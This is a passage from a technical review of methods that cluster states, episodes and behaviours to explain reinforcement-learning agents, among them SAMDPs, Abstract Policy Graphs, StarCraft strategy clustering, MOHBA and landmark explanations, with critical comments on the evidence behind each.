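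### From the map to a model

Grouping states by hand is slow and takes experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) said that it also left their group's earlier claim that agents have skills without any quantitative support. They replaced it with an automatically built model, the Semi Aggregated MDP (SAMDP). A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal model of a task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The SAMDP is a much smaller model in which clusters replace states and moves between clusters replace single actions.

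The method first describes each state by its two t-SNE coordinates and the agent's value estimate. It then rescales each number to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Next comes a version of k-means that takes time into account. Ordinary k-means looks at each state separately, so a brief detour on the map can put one state in a different cluster from its neighbours in time. The modified version compares a whole window of states with each centre $\mu_j$:

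$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_j \sum_{i=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the cluster centres are at 0 and 10, and five consecutive states have the values 1, 2, 6, 2 and 1. Ordinary k-means assigns the middle state to the centre at 10. With $w = 2$, the squared distances from the five states sum to 46 for the centre at 0 and 306 for the centre at 10, so the middle state is assigned to the centre at 0, like its neighbours.

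A skill is then any move from one cluster to another. It starts when the agent enters cluster $i$ and ends when it enters cluster $j$. The researchers don't specify what the agent does in between, but they calculate each skill's average length and reward from the recordings.

To get the transition probabilities, they count how often the agent leaves cluster $i$ for each other cluster. They ignore visits shorter than two steps and drop transitions with a probability below 0.1. This makes the graph readable but can remove a rare strategy. If 5 of every 100 exits from a cluster lead to an unusual way of playing, the graph won't show them.

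Even in a deterministic game, a nearly deterministic agent can leave a cluster in more than one way. Baram and colleagues give two reasons. They had the agent choose a random action 5% of the time, and the effects of those actions build up over a long skill. A cluster may also contain more than one kind of state, each leading to a different cluster.

Finally, the method builds many candidate models and compares them by four criteria.

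| Criterion | What it measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Difference between the values that the model implies and the agent's own estimates | Models that predict returns well |
| Inertia | Spread of the states within each cluster | Compact clusters |
| Entropy | Uncertainty about the next cluster | Few exits per cluster |
| Intensity factor | Steps within clusters compared with steps between them | Long stays |

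For the first criterion, the model's values follow from its rewards $r$, transition probabilities $P$, discount factor $\gamma$ and skill lengths $k$:

$$v = r + \gamma^k P v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = (I - \gamma^k P)^{-1} r.$$

(The papers print a plus sign in place of the minus, probably by mistake.)

The researchers tested 15 to 25 clusters and values of $w$ from 1 to 7. They considered smaller models too simple and larger ones too cumbersome. They ranked all combinations by each criterion, then compared the top entry in each of the four rankings, then the top two, and so on until one combination appeared in all four. The criteria conflict. In Breakout, narrow windows gave compact clusters with complicated transitions, while wide windows gave looser clusters in which the agent stayed longer.

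*Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), an earlier version, used 20 clusters with $w = 2$ and kept the lowest-entropy result of 160 runs. One of its Breakout clusters had a single main exit, and the average of its screens clearly showed the agent digging the left tunnel. Two others had many exits and blurred average screens. A cluster with both many exits and a blurred average screen probably mixes several kinds of play.

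The later SAMDP for Breakout recovered most of the structure the researchers had found by hand. But the two analyses are not independent, because both used t-SNE maps of the same kind of activations.

### Testing the model

To test whether the chosen model was better than chance, the researchers built 10,000 models from randomly clustered states. None scored better than the chosen model on any of the four criteria. This is a weak test because consecutive states are usually close together on the map, so almost any division that keeps neighbours together will have lower inertia and fewer exits than a random one. Even dividing the map into arbitrary squares would probably score better than the random models.

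The model's values were close to the agent's own estimates. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the value estimate is one of the three numbers used for clustering. But the model calculates its values from rewards and transitions, so the match was not guaranteed.

Zahavy and colleagues also tested the model on games they had not used to build it. From the training games, they worked out which move in each cluster had the highest expected return under the model. They then compared these moves with the transitions in the best and worst test games, and found a stronger correlation in the best games. The clusters therefore capture something about good play that carries over to new games by the same agent.

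The last test imagines a human operator who can take over when the agent is about to do badly. The researchers built an SAMDP from 100 games and estimated two sets of transition probabilities, one from the highest-scoring games and one from the lowest-scoring. They then followed 60 new games through the clusters. When the transitions so far became more likely under the low-scoring set than under the high-scoring one, they pressed an "eject button" and stopped the game. Baram and colleagues give these averages:

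| Game | All games | Games not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The agent did not play any better, although the researchers describe this result as a gain in performance. The second average is higher because it leaves out games that the rule had marked as bad. No operator took over, and the averages don't show how many games the rule stopped. The test does show that the route through the clusters helps predict how a game will end, although only slightly in Pacman. A simpler alarm, such as stopping when the agent's value estimate drops, might have worked as well, but the papers don't compare the two.

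### Two trips through the same corridor

Zahavy and colleagues use a small maze to show what can go wrong when the representation leaves something out. The agent has to reach a ball and return to its starting point. Its routes to the ball and back overlap. Each state consists of the agent's coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and a number $b$, which is 0 before the agent reaches the ball and 1 afterwards.

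Suppose an analyst clusters only the positions and gets three groups: the start S, a shared corridor C and the area around the ball B. Every episode follows the route S, C, B, C, S, so the corridor cluster mixes two skills, going to the ball and returning to the start. Half of the exits from C lead to B and half lead back to S, which makes the agent's direction look random in the graph, even though the agent always goes to B on the first pass and to S on the second.

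The researchers separate them by changing the coordinates:

$$\phi(x,y) = \begin{cases} (x,y) & \text{if } b = 0 \\ (2L-x,\,y) & \text{if } b = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the width of the maze. If $L = 10$, the position (3, 4) stays at (3, 4) on the way out and becomes (17, 4) on the way back. Clustering then gives two corridors with one exit each.

This worked because the researchers already knew that $b$ mattered. They argue that a DQN can learn a suitable representation by itself, and the Breakout map supports this because it separates play before the tunnel is finished from play afterwards. However, the Breakout screen shows which bricks are missing. If the screen did not show whether the agent had already reached the ball, clustering the activations of a network without memory could not separate the two trips.

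### Abstract Policy Graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states without a map. Ideally, the agent would act alike at every later step from all the states in a group. Checking this for every state would take too much computation, so they use the agent's value estimate as a substitute, because states with similar values probably lead to similar outcomes.

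The method needs a deterministic policy, its value function and a sample of recorded transitions. It also needs each state to be described by yes-or-no features. It starts with one group for each action. Within each group, it calculates the importance of every feature $f$,

$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of states in which the feature is absent and present, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of those states. It finds the feature with the largest importance in any group, ignoring the sign, and splits that group in two. It repeats this until no importance is above a chosen threshold, and then counts the transitions between groups. The result is an Abstract Policy Graph.

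Topin and Veloso's test task, PrereqWorld, has a version small enough to follow by hand. The agent has to make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. It does not need item 2. Making item 3 also requires item 4 and uses it up. The agent loses one point on every step except the last. An agent with no items should make item 4, then item 3, then item 4 again, and finally item 1.

There are four states in which the agent should make item 4, because it may or may not have item 3 and may or may not have item 2. Their value is −3 without item 3 and −1 with it. The importance of item 3 is therefore $2 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 1$ in absolute value, while the importance of item 2 is 0. Splitting on item 3 reduces the eight unfinished states to four groups in a single chain:

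make 4 (without item 3) → make 3 → make 4 (with item 3) → make 1.

The split separates two occasions when the agent does the same thing for different reasons, as the change of coordinates did in the maze. However, whether the split happens depends on the threshold. Topin and Veloso's algorithm splits only groups above the threshold, which they set to 1 in their experiments. At that threshold, the states for making item 4 in this small example would stay together, with half of their transitions leading to making item 3 and half to making item 1.

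One advantage over the Atari maps is that an action and the feature values used in the splits describe each group exactly, so nobody needs example screens to see what its members have in common. The weakness is that the method uses value as a substitute. Two states at the same distance from the goal can have the same value even if the agent takes a different route from each, and the method may merge them if the next action is the same.

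The main tests used a task with 15 items and 32,768 states. Given transitions from only 10% of the unfinished states, the method correctly identified whether a feature mattered in more than 93% of cases, rising to 98.7% with 80% of the states. It could also predict the agent's later actions consistently when the task was deterministic. When making an item used up its ingredients only some of the time, the predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. The graphs stayed small, even for tasks with more than a billion states.

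These results come from a task that suits the method very well, with yes-or-no features and clear dependencies. The researchers calculated the policies and values with value iteration, a classical algorithm, instead of training a neural network. They didn't test whether the graph helps people understand an agent better.

### What the arrows add

A list of clusters shows which kinds of situations occur and how often. Arrows between the clusters show the order of events, any loops, and where the agent's path can branch.

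In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) grouped 5,000 states of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, into ten clusters. They found loops and a branch that a list of ten postures would not have shown. The robot usually went through clusters 0 to 5 and back to 0, which took it from the air to a landing on the front leg and up again. From cluster 5, it went next to cluster 0 in 276 of 546 cases and to cluster 6 in 244. From cluster 6, it took a longer way back to cluster 0 through clusters 7, 8 and 9.

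To explain the branch, the researchers fitted separate simple models to the states before each continuation. The body's tilting speed influenced the robot's actions much more strongly before the move to cluster 6. The researchers describe the branch as a sign of flexible control, but add that the longer loop seems to occur when the agent fails to return to cluster 0. The graph is consistent with either a planned change of gait or a recovery from a bad jump.

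They had chosen the number of clusters that made the next cluster as predictable as possible, as measured by the entropy of the transitions. In their follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), they point out a loophole. If the clusters are so large that the agent nearly always stays in the same one, the next cluster is easy to predict and the entropy is low, but the graph shows almost nothing. Their new score for $K$ clusters counts only moves between clusters:

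$$C_{\text{ext}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,(1 - P_{ii})\,\max_{j \neq i} P_{ij},$$

where $w_i$ is the share of states in cluster $i$. The score is high when the agent leaves clusters often and usually for the same destination. The researchers also cluster on the action, the next state and the next action as well as the current state, so that two similar postures with different continuations can end up in different clusters.

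The score rose from 0.174 to 0.462 for Ant, a four-legged robot. It rose only from 0.007 to 0.023 for the two-legged Walker2D, because that robot still spent most steps within the same cluster. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the new method selects clusters by this score and its features already include the next state.

The intensity factor in the SAMDP instead rewards long stays. Each choice suits its purpose, since digging a tunnel takes many steps while a phase of HalfCheetah's stride lasts about one step. An analyst has to decide which time scale matters before using the criteria to select a graph.

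### When the route so far matters

The arrows are a complete model of the agent only if the grouped process is Markovian, meaning that the probability of the next cluster depends only on the current one. The grouped process often lacks this property even when the original task has it.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which state 2a leads to state 3 and state 2b leads to state 4. If an analyst merges 2a and 2b, no single probability of moving from the merged state to state 3 is right, because the probability depends on how the agent got there. The usual solution is a weighted average of the original probabilities. In a graph built from recordings, the weights depend on how often the agent visited each state, so recording from different starting points can change the graph's transition probabilities even if the policy stays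 the same.

The errors grow when an analyst multiplies the probabilities on the arrows to get the probability of a whole route. In the maze, the graph gives the route S, C, B, C, S a probability of $1 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, although the agent takes it every time. The graph also gives a probability of one half to turning back before reaching the ball, which never happens. These route probabilities can be wrong even when each arrow correctly summarizes how often the agent made that move. Baram and colleagues state that they do not claim their model is Markovian.

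An analyst can check for this by counting the exits from each cluster separately for each previous cluster. In the maze, that solves the problem, because an agent that came from the start always goes to the ball. In HalfCheetah, it would hardly help, because 537 of the 546 arrivals in cluster 5 came from cluster 4. The difference is in how fast the body is tilting, so the analyst needs a finer grouping of states.

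In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) build on both Zahavy's and Topin's work and offer a way to keep the history. They study robot arms, mostly with policies trained to imitate demonstrations instead of to maximize rewards. To build a graph, they average the policy's own embeddings over short windows, cluster the averages with k-means, and add two end nodes for success and failure. Because they are not sure that the transitions are Markovian, they also provide a prefix tree, in which each node stands for the sequence of clusters so far. In the maze, the corridor before the ball and the corridor after it would be separate nodes. The tree grows with every new order of events, so by default it hides branches that fewer than 2% of the episodes follow.

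They also tested their graphs with people. Eighteen participants looked at 60 recordings for each of three tasks and decided which new demonstrations would most improve the robot. When they could choose, 16 preferred the graph to a video browser. The participants rated the work as taking 37.6% less effort with the graph than with the browser, but their decisions were about as good with either. In one of the three tasks, none of the available choices made a significant difference to the robot's success, which made it harder to detect an advantage for the graph.

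Readable graphs are not always the most accurate. Bauer and colleagues compared their clusters with the moments when the gripper opened or closed, a rough sign of a switch between subtasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was 0.264 when they clustered the policy embeddings directly and 0.160 when they compressed the embeddings with UMAP first. They still use UMAP by default because they found its graphs the easiest to read.

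## Grouping whole episodes and parts of them

In a graph of states, the analyst has to trace a strategy as a route from cluster to cluster. If she clusters whole episodes instead, each strategy should form its own group. She then has to work out what the episodes in each group have in common, and whether the agent or the starting situation made them alike.

### Four groups of StarCraft episodes

Sequeira and colleagues drew 1,000 random maps for their StarCraft II combat task and had three agents play each one: the expert with the six hand-written rules, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and an agent that acted at random. The expert destroyed the enemy command centre in 52% of its episodes, the trained agent in 13% and the random agent in 4%. The trained agent was the best of several. The researchers kept it despite its poor results because they wanted to describe strategies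 of any quality.

The researchers clustered 900 episodes of the expert and, separately, 900 of the trained agent. They applied hierarchical clustering to the embedding described earlier, using complete linkage and the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings but not their size. They compared partitions into two to ten clusters, and the four-cluster partition had the highest Calinski–Harabasz score for both agents. To find out what each cluster contained, they watched replays and plotted the units' positions over time.

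| Agent | Episodes | What usually happens | Command centre destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 245 | Obstacles block the route and there is no Starport; the army often takes a side building and later loses all its units | 40% |
| Expert | 224 | The army stays where it is, or takes one side building and then stays there | not listed |
| Expert | 224 | The route is open and the army advances on the command centre | 72% |
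| Expert | 207 | The army captures the Starport, and the aircraft destroy the command centre while the ground units wait | 100% |
| Trained | 535 | The army tries to take a side building, then wanders around the middle of the map and avoids the enemy | not listed |
| Trained | 158 | The army captures the Starport and attacks with aircraft | 70% |
| Trained | 2 | Too few episodes to describe | not listed |
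| Trained | 205 | The army loses all its units while attacking a side building | not listed |

The percentages for the expert add up to about 466 victories, which is 52% of 900, so its cautious group must contain hardly any victories. The trained agent also won almost only when it used the Starport. That group accounts for about 111 of the roughly 117 victories expected in 900 episodes at the agent's average success rate of 13%. The average doesn't show that the agent had learned one plan that usually worked but rarely carried it out.

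Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the clustering score can be a good indication of how many strategies an agent has. It's hard to agree in the case of the trained agent, because one of its four groups contains only two episodes.

### Describing a group in temporal logic

Descriptions based on replays depend on who is watching, so Sequeira and colleagues also had a program describe each group in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The statements combine yes-or-no features, such as "the command centre has defenders", with operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". An agent that sometimes acts at random may do something 95% of the time and still fail an ordinary "always", so the researchers added a soft version that requires a statement to hold for at least a share $r$ of the time.

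The program looked for short tactics of two forms. One links a condition $C$ to an action $A$:

$$F\big(C \land X\,(G_{[0,d;\,r]}\,A)\big).$$

This means that at some point $C$ holds, and from the next step on, the agent does $A$ for at least a share $r$ of a period of length $d$. The other form links an action to a goal $G$ (here a feature, not the operator "always"):

$$F\big(U_{[1,1000;\,r]}(A \land \lnot G,\; G)\big).$$

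At some point while $G$ is false, the agent starts doing $A$, and it does $A$ for at least a fraction $r$ of the time until $G$ becomes true. The program tried all combinations of features with 15 values of $d$ and four values of $r$. The researchers had first hoped to search for complete strategies, but there were too many possible combinations.

Plenty of these formulas hold by accident. An army that moves around at random will also come close to the command centre now and then. For each formula, the program therefore computed the share $p$ of the group's episodes that satisfied it and the share $q$ of the random agent's episodes that did. If $p$ is at least as large as $q$, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

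$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and otherwise it is zero. In the expert's open-route group, for example, the army came close to the command centre in every episode, but so did the random agent in half of its own, and the score is only about 0.7. The table lists the highest-scoring tactic that the researchers published for each of the expert's groups.

| Expert's group | Tactic | Expert | Random agent | Score |
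|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked route, no Starport | Ground units target the command centre until it is destroyed | 39% | 1% | 1.34 |
| Cautious | The command centre has defenders, and the ground units do nothing for 200 steps | 34% | 0% | 7.27 |
| Open route | The army is close to the command centre, and the ground units target it for 50 steps | 75% | 0% | 3.58 |
| Starport | The agent has aircraft, and they target the command centre for 60 steps | 100% | 0% | 23.03 |

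Sequeira and colleagues see a good match between the groups and the expert's rules, and for three groups this seems right. The expert attacks an undefended command centre directly if the route is open, sends only its aircraft once it has some, and does nothing when no other rule applies.

There is less evidence for the remaining rules, which depend on the relative strength of the two forces. The program found that the expert's ground units target the command centre for 50 steps after gaining an advantage, but this held in only 2% of the blocked-route episodes, or about five of them. The test also wasn't blind, because the researchers chose the features partly by looking at the expert's rules. They could expect to find a rule about the Starport because they had included features for it.

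The scores also need to be read with care. If the random agent never satisfies a formula, $q$ is zero and the score would be infinite, so the program replaces zero with a tiny number. The published scores imply that this number was $10^{-10}$, which caps the score at 23.03. In the cautious group, a formula that held in 34% of the episodes scored 7.27, and one that held in 45% scored only 1.78. The difference comes almost entirely from the random agent, which apparently never satisfied the first formula but satisfied the second a few times in its 1,000 episodes.

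This matters more for the trained agent, because its table of formulas appears to have two labels swapped. The percentages for the group of 205 episodes are all 50% or 100%, as expected from two episodes, while those for the group of two include 85% and 96%, which two episodes cannot produce. If the labels are swapped, the tactic that Sequeira and colleagues attribute to the large group, destroying the side buildings and then moving on the command centre's defenders, comes from a single episode, which still scored 10.82.

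They also infer that the trained agent wandered because it was indecisive, reasoning that purposeful behaviour would have produced a tactic. This argument is weak because the program searched only for tactics of two simple forms.

### Strategies or maps

The embedding included features of the map, such as whether there is a Starport and whether obstacles block the way to the command centre. The clusters therefore partly sort episodes by map, and some descriptions in the table of groups describe maps. The open-route group, for example, has 224 of the expert's 900 episodes, or 24.9%. The rule for an immediate attack should apply on one map in four, which is almost exactly the same share, so the group may be little more than the episodes played on those maps.

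Leaving out the map features wouldn't solve the problem, because the action features also depend on the map. An army can only advance towards a Starport, or target a particular type of enemy, on a map that has one. Action features made up 4,119 of the 4,179 numbers in each of the expert's embeddings, and map features made up the other 60.

The maps don't fully explain the grouping, though. The expert and the trained agent played on the same 1,000 maps, yet one agent's episodes fell into four groups of similar size, while more than half of the other's fell into a single group. Clustering both agents' episodes together would test this more directly, by showing how often the same map leads to different groups. Sequeira and colleagues don't report such a test.

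They also acknowledge that clustering finds patterns over an entire episode, while a tactic may take up only part of it, so the groups may not separate the tactics. They suggest cutting each episode at the points where a decision strongly affects the outcome and analysing the pieces. The random agent would then be a poor baseline, since it might never face the same decisions.

### Segments of a car's path

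Remman and Lekkas clustered parts of episodes in Mountain Car. They used TRACLUS, an algorithm from 2007 that other researchers have applied to the paths of hurricanes and wild animals. TRACLUS can group a stretch that two paths share even if the complete paths are very different.

After TRACLUS cuts the paths into segments, it compares segments from all episodes. The distance between two segments combines how far apart they lie sideways, how far one is shifted along the other, and how much their directions differ.

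To choose the radius for the modified DBSCAN that groups the segments, Remman and Lekkas followed the original method and minimised an entropy. Let $N_i$ be the number of segments within the radius of segment $i$, including $i$ itself. Then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{N_i}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

The entropy is highest when the radius is so small that each segment's only neighbour is itself, or so large that every segment neighbours all the others, because the shares $p_i$ are then equal. At radii in between, the entropy is lower if some regions are more crowded than others.

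The six Breakout games with breakthrough times of 10, 11, 14, 15, 30 and 31 seconds can stand in for segments. With a radius of 1 second, each game has two neighbours, counting itself, and the entropy is 2.585. With a radius of 5 seconds, the early games have four neighbours each and the late ones two, and the entropy falls to its lowest value, 2.522. The average number of neighbours is then 3.3, so a cluster would require at least 4 neighbours and the two late games could never form one. A threshold based on the average makes it harder for rarer behaviours to form clusters, which may be one reason so many segments ended up as noise.

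In their version of the task, the car loses one point per step and gains 100 for reaching the top of the right-hand hill. They ran PCA on the 64 activations from their 100 episodes and found that 13 components accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance, so they had PaCMAP compress the activations to 13 numbers per step. After clustering, they drew the segments on a plot of the car's position and speed, where a person can see what the car was doing.

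One of the 17 clusters Remman and Lekkas found without compression mixed accelerating right while moving right, accelerating left while moving right, and accelerating left while moving left. They consider the 42 clusters from the compressed activations more meaningful, but at least one of these also seemed to mix different kinds of behaviour. They blamed this on the policy, which they say acts poorly in that region, rather than on the clustering. If either the clustering method or the agent can cause a mixed cluster, mixed clusters can't show which clustering is better.

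Remman and Lekkas then looked at starts where the car has barely enough or not quite enough energy to reach the goal directly. In one episode, the car began in a cluster where it accelerates right, apparently to climb the hill. It soon entered another cluster, where it accelerated left and rolled back. They suspected that the attempt to climb was a mistake from the beginning, so they forced the car to accelerate left for the first step only. The return rose from 17 to 22.

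Another episode started in a cluster where the policy switches the direction of acceleration. Forcing the car to accelerate fully to the right for the first three steps raised the return from 37 to 41. Since each step lowers the return by one point, the change shortened this episode from 63 steps to 59, and the earlier change shortened its episode from 83 to 78.

This experiment goes further than most work on clusters because Remman and Lekkas used the clusters to predict that a different action would do better, then tried that action. Both predictions were right, but they covered only two starting states, in a region the researchers chose because they knew the physics of the task. Forcing other first actions from all 100 starts would have shown whether such improvements are more common where the clusters look inconsistent. Remman and Lekkas concede that domain knowledge alone could have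 uncovered the poor behaviour in such a simple task.

The episode that began with the switch in direction also shares its first cluster with another episode, but in one the car then drove straight up to the goal, and in the other it first climbed the opposite hill. An analyst who predicted the route from this cluster alone would be wrong about one of the two episodes.

### Breakout by the agent's own estimates

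The StarCraft features came from the game and the Mountain Car activations from inside the network. *IxDRL* clustered 1,000 Breakout recordings by the averages of six of the agent's estimates, including value, confidence and uncertainty about future rewards. These are the five groups the researchers chose to present, with the standard deviation after each plus-minus sign.

| Group | Recordings | Lives left | Points | Steps |
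|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the game, little progress | 451 | 3.5 | 11.5 ± 13.5 | 248 ± 238 |
| Early in the game, good progress | 226 | 3.7 | 318.4 ± 28.8 | 2,879 ± 1,131 |
| Ball bounces above the wall | 70 | 1 | 359 ± 0 | 740 ± 0 |
| Late in the game, few bricks left | 190 | 0.3 | 29.3 ± 15.2 | 332 ± 181 |
| Life lost on the right-hand side | 63 | 2 | 37 ± 0 | 166 ± 0 |

Two of the groups have no variation in points or length. In the group where the ball bounces above the wall, the agent clears the bricks on both sides, and the ball then destroys the wall from above. This is the clearest strategy in the table, but all 70 recordings have 359 points and 740 steps, so they are almost certainly copies of one stretch of play. The 63 recordings in the last group look like copies too. Identical recordings have zero distance between them, so any clustering method would group them together,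 and the count of 70 doesn't measure how reliably the agent would use this strategy in a slightly different game.

The other three groups mostly reflect the stage of the game and how well it was going. The groups differ mainly in the agent's value estimate, which is a forecast of its score, and in the measure of uncertainty about future rewards. They are therefore likely to differ in score too, even though, as the researchers point out, the clustering didn't use the score or the number of lives.

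The groups can still help a developer decide where an agent needs more training, which is the toolkit's main purpose, but the researchers did not test this with users.

### Behaviour clusters in capture the flag

With several agents, a strategy may belong to a team. In a capture-the-flag game, each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. Waiting at the enemy's base makes more sense for an agent if a teammate is defending their own base.

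Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind published an early study of this kind, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). They trained a population of 30 agents on a version of Quake III Arena. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens and their game points, and each five-minute game took place on a new random map. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

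To find out how the agents played, the researchers adapted an approach from models of mouse behaviour and grouped short stretches of play into 32 clusters without using labels. They describe three of these in the main text:

- In opponent base camping, an agent waits in the other team's base for the flag to reappear. It was common early in training.
- In teammate following, an agent follows a teammate who is carrying the flag. It became very frequent midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
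- In home base defence, an agent guards its own flag. It became more frequent again towards the end.

After clustering, researchers can count how often each behaviour occurs and compare agents. Jaderberg and colleagues did this over 450,000 training games, as well as for human players and for agents with parts of the design removed. Base camping occurred only in agents whose network works on both a fast and a slow time scale. This comparison is more informative than the cluster alone because it links a behaviour to a difference between agents.

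The rise in home defence is consistent with a change in how agents weighted game events. Each agent learned these weights, and late in training, the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag about doubled. The clusters were formed from play, not from these weights, so the agreement is some evidence that the two changes are related. But many things change during training, so it doesn't prove that the larger penalty caused the defending.

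### Separating a team's strategy from its members'

In capture the flag, the clusters described what individual players did. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tried to cluster the behavior of the team and of each member at the same time. Their method, MOHBA, needs only recordings of states and actions, not the agents' networks, their rewards, or any information about which policy produced a recording.

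MOHBA learns a list of numbers $w$ that describes the team's behaviour in an episode and another list $z^i$ for each agent $i$. A network has to predict each agent's actions from the state and from $z^i$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t, z^i)\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{KL}\big(q(z^i|\tau)\,\|\,p(z^i|w)\big) + D_{KL}\big(q(w|\tau)\,\|\,p(w)\big)\Big].$$

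The first expectation rewards correct predictions. In the second, $q$ is the distribution inferred from the recorded episode $\tau$, and $p$ is the one assumed beforehand. The divergence for $z^i$ is small when an agent's behaviour is predictable from the team's behaviour $w$, which links the agent and team levels. The last divergence keeps $w$ close to a mixture of Gaussians, which encourages clusters. $\beta$ sets the weight of these divergences.

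A small game shows why two levels are useful. Two agents can each go to region A or region B. Both earn a point per step if they both go to A or if they split up, but nothing if they both go to B. Across 50 training runs, each agent learned two behaviours, which would allow four combinations. Omidshafiei and colleagues found three team-level clusters, matching the three combinations that earn points. In one training run, the team kept switching between two clusters. The individual lists showed that one agent had settled on a region while the other kept switching between the two.

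MOHBA predicted actions better than two simpler methods, one of which had no separate lists for the agents. In a task where three agents climb hills, its error was 1.3, compared with 4.8 and 6.9 for the other two. The extra level improved the predictions and made the result easier to interpret, but the clusters were only about as compact as those of the method without separate lists.

The strongest check used hide-and-seek agents that OpenAI had trained and published. The agents' policies were saved at four stages of training, which people had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 episodes at each stage, mixed them together, and trained MOHBA without the labels. The groups in the resulting plots matched the four stages well. Players and objects started in random places at every stage, so differences in starting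 positions are unlikely to explain the match.

The labels, however, apply to policies rather than episodes, and an agent from the "ramp use" stage doesn't necessarily use a ramp in every game. The experiment therefore shows that the method can distinguish four policies by their behaviour, but not whether it would find several strategies within one policy. Most of the paper's other data came from many training runs, so it leaves the same question open. The comparison with the labels also relies mainly on coloured plots, without a score such as the adjusted Rand index.

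### Landmarks

People who work with a robot need to know what it will do, and a plot of clusters is of little use for that. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore turned clusters into short picture stories in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*.

One task studied by Pandya and colleagues is a maze in which two players each have to fetch a jewel and take it to an exit. A door blocks each jewel and opens only while the other player stands on a button. The players can cooperate in several ways, depending on who stands on which button and when. An earlier model, trained on recordings of pairs of people, represents each way of cooperating as a list of numbers called a strategy vector. The researchers clustered these vectors with k-means and chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score.

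For each cluster, the researchers looked for landmarks, states that all the cluster's episodes pass through. In the maze, one landmark might be the state in which the robot has the upper jewel and the human is on the upper button. They found landmarks by dividing the positions into a grid and clustering the states that the episodes visited. Because they set the number of landmarks themselves, some landmarks may not be states that every episode in the cluster passes through.

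The first landmark should show the point where the strategies separate. They found it by looking for states $s$ in which the policy's action probabilities differ strongly between the $k$ strategies:

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s,z_i)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s,z_j)\big) > t,$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the centres of two clusters and $t$ is a threshold. Most of these states showed the two players just before they committed to one plan.

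The researchers then gave ChatGPT the rules of the maze and the players' positions at two consecutive landmarks, and asked it to describe in fewer than 15 words what had happened between them. The model didn't receive the recording, so it had to guess the route. Guessing is safe enough in a small maze with fixed rules, but in a more complicated task the text could describe events that never took place.

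The user study collected usable data from 43 people. They played in the maze and in a second task, which was to cross a space without colliding with two robots. Some saw landmark pictures with text, some videos that paused at the landmarks, some plain videos of each strategy, and some got no explanation. The table shows which explanations did significantly better than no explanation.

| Measure | Maze | Crossing task |
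|---|---|---|
| Faster first game | Landmark pictures, landmark videos | All three |
| More strategies tried | Landmark pictures, landmark videos | All three |
| Cooperation felt smoother | None | All three |
| Faster with a new, silent partner | None | None |

In the maze, people also followed the robot's suggested strategy more often with landmark pictures than with plain videos. In the crossing task, the type of explanation didn't affect how often they followed it. Pandya and colleagues think landmarks help more in the maze because the players depend on each other, whereas in the crossing task they only have to stay out of each other's way. The lack of any effect with a new partner may be due to practice, since everyone had already played the task several times. The groups were also small, with 7 to 14 people each.

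The plain videos came from the same clusters as the landmarks, so the study compares ways of presenting a strategy and does not test the clustering. In the maze, the researchers replaced the trained policy with a planner that moves the robot from one landmark to the next. The policy had been too unreliable in a pilot study, where it completed one of the strategies with only 25% of the participants. The explanations matched the robot's behaviour because the researchers had built that behaviour from the same landmarks.

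## Methods that combine single decisions with clusters

An analyst can also cluster explanations of single decisions, such as saliency maps, to see whether an agent relies on different information at different stages of a game. Another method starts from one decision and looks for the cluster of past episodes that led the agent to make it. Researchers have tried both methods, and others have tested whether people understand an agent better when they see explanations of single decisions together with explanations of its overall behavior.

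### A relevance map for every frame

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) SpRAy first uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make a heat map for each input. LRP divides the output among the pixels so that their shares add up to the output, whereas the gradient and blur methods measure how much the output would change if the frame changed.

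The division begins at the output for the chosen action and works backwards through the network. Each unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

If a unit has a relevance of 6, and two units below it contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, those two units receive relevances of 4 and 2. For the Atari agents, the researchers counted only positive contributions. They used a different rule in the lowest layer, because the black background has a pixel value of zero and would otherwise receive no relevance.

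### From maps to clusters

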